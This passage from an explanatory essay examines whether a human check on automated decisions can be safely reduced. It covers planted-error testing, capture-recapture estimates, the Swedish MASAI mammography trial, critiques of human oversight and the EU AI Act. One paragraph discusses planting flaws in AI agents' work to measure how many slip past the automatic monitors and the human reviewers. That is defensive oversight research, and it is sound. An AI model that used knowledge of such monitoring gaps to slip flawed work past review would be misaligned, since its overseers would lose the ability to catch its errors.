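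Planted errors can be too easy to find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, point out that some of the planted images look artificial, which could undermine the test. An officer may learn to recognise the fakes without getting better at finding bombs. In 2000, the US aviation regulator was already planning to investigate this by comparing officers' performance on fictional and real threats (Monichetti and Snyder, *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image*).

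Planting errors also makes them more common, which helps people find them. Airports use false images partly for this reason. The catch rate may therefore fall once the planting stops, so an office that is satisfied with the rate should keep planting errors.

Asking reviewers how well they are doing is no substitute for testing them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and that managers compare how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is wrong. If software is known to be wrong 2 percent of the time and a reviewer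 never overrides it, the reviewer is probably not checking its output.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws throughout the work of their own AI agents and measure the share that gets past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. It reports that less than 0.01 percent of the agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. If reviewers saw a random 0.01 percent, even perfect ones would find only one planted flaw in 10,000. The share of flaws they catch therefore depends almost entirely on whether the monitors send them the right cases.

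### Estimating what two reviewers missed

An office can also estimate how many errors it misses, without planting any, by having two people review the same cases separately and comparing what they find. Biologists developed this method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. Together they have found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20). The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, so she appears to catch half of all errors. If her 30 errors are half of the total, the total is 60:

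total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

They therefore missed about 10, though chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. With these counts, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 50, which would mean they missed nothing, to about 70.

The bigger problem is that the method assumes one reviewer finding an error doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. Suppose the files also contain 40 stale records that neither reviewer can detect, because both work only from the file. The counts are still 40, 30 and 20, and the formula still gives 60, but the true total is 100 errors, of which the reviewers have missed 50.

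The estimate can be just as wrong when each reviewer has some chance of catching every error. If there are 30 obvious errors, each with a 90 percent chance of being caught by a given reviewer, and 70 subtle ones, each with a 20 percent chance, each reviewer finds about 41 errors. About 27 of these, mostly obvious ones, are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 62 errors, when there are 100. The large overlap makes the reviewers look thorough, but it arises mainly because both find the same errors easy to catch.

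The estimate will instead be too high if one reviewer looks mostly for wrong sums and the other mostly for old records, because they will find few of the same errors.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. El Emam and Laitenberger noted that little research had tested it with only two inspectors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. An office with two reviewers should therefore treat the estimate as a rough minimum, and give at least one reviewer sources outside the file.

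### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden is the best test so far of using AI to reduce a human check. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The trial tested whether one radiologist would be enough for most women if an AI system chose which scans needed two.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned half of them to the usual two readers. For the other half, an AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. The radiologists saw the scores. For scans scoring 8 or more, they could also see marks on suspicious areas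 after reading the scan without the marks.

The trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, covers the first 80,033 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3 percent fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. They found 244 cancers with the AI and 203 without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. The AI gave about 7 percent of its group's scans a score of 10, and these contained 85 percent of the cancers that screening found in that group.

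Finding more cancers does not prove that one reader is safe, because that reader might still miss cancers that are only found later. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12 percent fewer than the 1.76 in the other group.

That difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new process if it caused at most 20 percent more interval cancers, or roughly one extra case per 2,800 women. The plausible range ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the process narrowly passed. Gommers and colleagues did not show that it reduced interval cancers.

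Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both. Some of the extra detections may not have helped the patient, because some cancers that have not yet spread into surrounding tissue might never cause harm. In the first report, the AI group had 60 of these cancers and the other group had 38.

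The trial provides much less evidence about bad inputs. Nobody deliberately introduced errors, such as swapping two women's scans, inserting an old image or altering a medical history, to test whether one reader would miss them more often than two. Each woman also had a new mammogram, so the AI worked from current images rather than a description written years earlier.

The trial had some protection against faulty images. Radiologists could ask for a new scan if the picture was poor, and did so for about one woman in 1,000 in each group. The AI failed to process scans for 0.8 percent of women, and those scans were read in the usual way. Staff also had information that the AI lacked. Among women whose scans had one reader, about a quarter of the recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

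All the reading took place at one hospital unit, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The software has also changed since. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. That is an improvement, but a hospital buying the system today would not get quite the process that the trial tested. Lång and colleagues also warned that radiologists might rely more on the AI over time if studies show it to be safe.

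### The case against keeping people by default

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that keeping a check as a precaution, without knowing whether it works, can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. The requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable, and when the system does harm, the blame can fall on frontline staff instead of the people who chose the system.

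*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer has no practical ability to exercise independent judgement. Cigna's doctors, who had about a second for each refusal, are a clear example. Their signatures gave patients very little protection but helped the refusals look like medical decisions.

Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, to produce evidence that any human oversight works, and to submit both to public review. He does not conclude that the algorithm should run unsupervised. An office whose check fails a test can therefore keep the check, remove it, give the reviewer better sources, or stop using the software.

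Needless checks also cause delay. In the Swedish trial, radiologists had to read about 5,000 of the scans scoring 1 to 7 to find one cancer. That would take 100 hours at the rate Lång and colleagues assume, 50 scans an hour. A second reading of those scans would take another 100 hours and mostly find cancers that the first reader had already found. Where radiologists are scarce, this extra work makes other patients wait longer.

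Defenders of human oversight accept much of this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one of several layers of safety, which works only if errors are detectable and the overseer can identify them and act on them effectively. On this view, Green has found badly designed checks, which are not a reason to give up on checking. In Medicare's Texas pilot, physicians approved more than half of the requests that had initially failed, which suggests that people with a full file and real authority do change decisions.

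*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before release can't cover everything an AI agent might do, so somebody has to supervise it while it works. It agrees with Green that reviewing finished outputs is not enough, but calls for involving people earlier. The same reasoning applies to records, because they can go out of date after a system is approved. For example, an agency may approve a sound system in January, and an employer listed in its records may close in March.

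Both sides argue with more confidence than their evidence justifies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of the research is conceptual or based on artificial tasks, and that little is known about how people oversee AI in real work. Green's demand for evidence is therefore the most useful part of his case, and it should apply equally to a manager who wants to remove a check.

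### Removing a check in stages

Whether the council can remove its check depends on the records involved. On the earlier figures, removing it makes sense only where fewer than 1.25 percent of cases are wrong. The error rate across the whole office is 2.3 percent, but some records are much more reliable than others.

Suppose payroll data has confirmed half of the incomes within the past month, and 0.2 percent of these are wrong. Since the average across all incomes is 2 percent, 3.8 percent of the other half must be wrong. The AI's processing errors raise the two error rates to 0.5 and 4.1 percent. The office can stop checking the first group and keep checking the second. It would then decide about 565 cases a day instead of 300, and 0.66 percent of its decisions would be wrong. That is more than the 0.46 percent with every case checked, but less than the 1 percent before the office bought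 the AI.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reviewers see. Sending them the cases where the AI is least confident would let stale records through, so the date and source of each record's last confirmation are a better guide to which cases to review.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review a system needs. In a test that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, two AI systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, but to reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's.

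The council could remove the check in four stages.

| Stage | Cases that skip the check | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure | None | The office knows the catch rate for planted input errors and planted processing errors |
| 2. Run in parallel | None | Outside evidence shows that fewer than 1.25 percent of recently confirmed cases would be wrong without the check |
| 3. Partial removal | A random half of recently confirmed cases | Three months without setting off the trigger |
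| 4. Wider removal | All recently confirmed cases | None, because monthly sampling continues |

For the second stage, a sample of about 1,000 cases should be enough. If five are wrong, the true error rate is very probably below 1.2 percent. Choosing cases at random in the third stage lets the office compare similar applicants with and without the check and learn whether the check had been preventing errors as well as catching them.

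Before the office removes a check, it should decide what result would lead it to restore the check. The Swedish researchers agreed beforehand that they could halt their trial if the AI group's detection rate fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Council staff could compare 400 of the skipped cases with outside evidence every month, and restore the check if six or more are wrong. This would take about 100 hours a month, or 6 percent of the office's time.

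If the true error rate stays at 0.5 percent, this rule gives a false alarm in fewer than one month in fifty. If the rate rises to 2.3 percent, the rule gives an alarm in about nine months in ten. At 1.25 percent, it does so in only about four months in ten, so the office should also look at the total over several months to detect small rises.

Some events should prompt an organisation to restore the check without waiting for a sample. These include a new version of the software, a new source of records, the closure of a large employer, and a single error that causes serious harm. HMRC had no such rule when calls from claimants began to increase.

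A trigger works only if experienced people are still available to do the check, and HMRC lacked them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers regularly practise without the machine's help. The council should keep some of its reviewers on the monthly samples, and accept in advance that restoring the check will slow the office down and create a queue. Someone whose targets don't include the number of cases closed should make the decision.

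None of this suits an action that nobody can undo. A military planner, for example, can't wait for six wrong strikes in a sample of 400. The planner can instead plant false entries in a practice target list, but should keep the check on the real list even if the results are good.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many that decide on public benefits or credit. It doesn't cover purely military systems. Article 14, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 14 Human oversight*, is mainly about design. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

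Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every case. The exception is identifying people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it (*Article 14*), although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other systems, a staged removal like the council's appears compatible with the article, provided somebody can still monitor the system and step in.

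The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but that may be too short to trace a false record that surfaces in an appeal a year later.

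The article is surprisingly weak on input data. Deployers who control the data must ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, but the article doesn't require the records to be up to date. Last year's income is relevant to a housing claim, and a set of old incomes can represent the applicants fairly well even if many of the figures are now wrong. EU data protection law does require personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, but it covers only information about people, so it wouldn't apply to a database of buildings.

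An organisation also can't avoid these duties by keeping a person in the process. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines.

Neither article's duties apply yet. An amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for benefits, credit and similar uses, and the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installs a system before December 2027 could therefore run it for more than two years before Article 26 applies.
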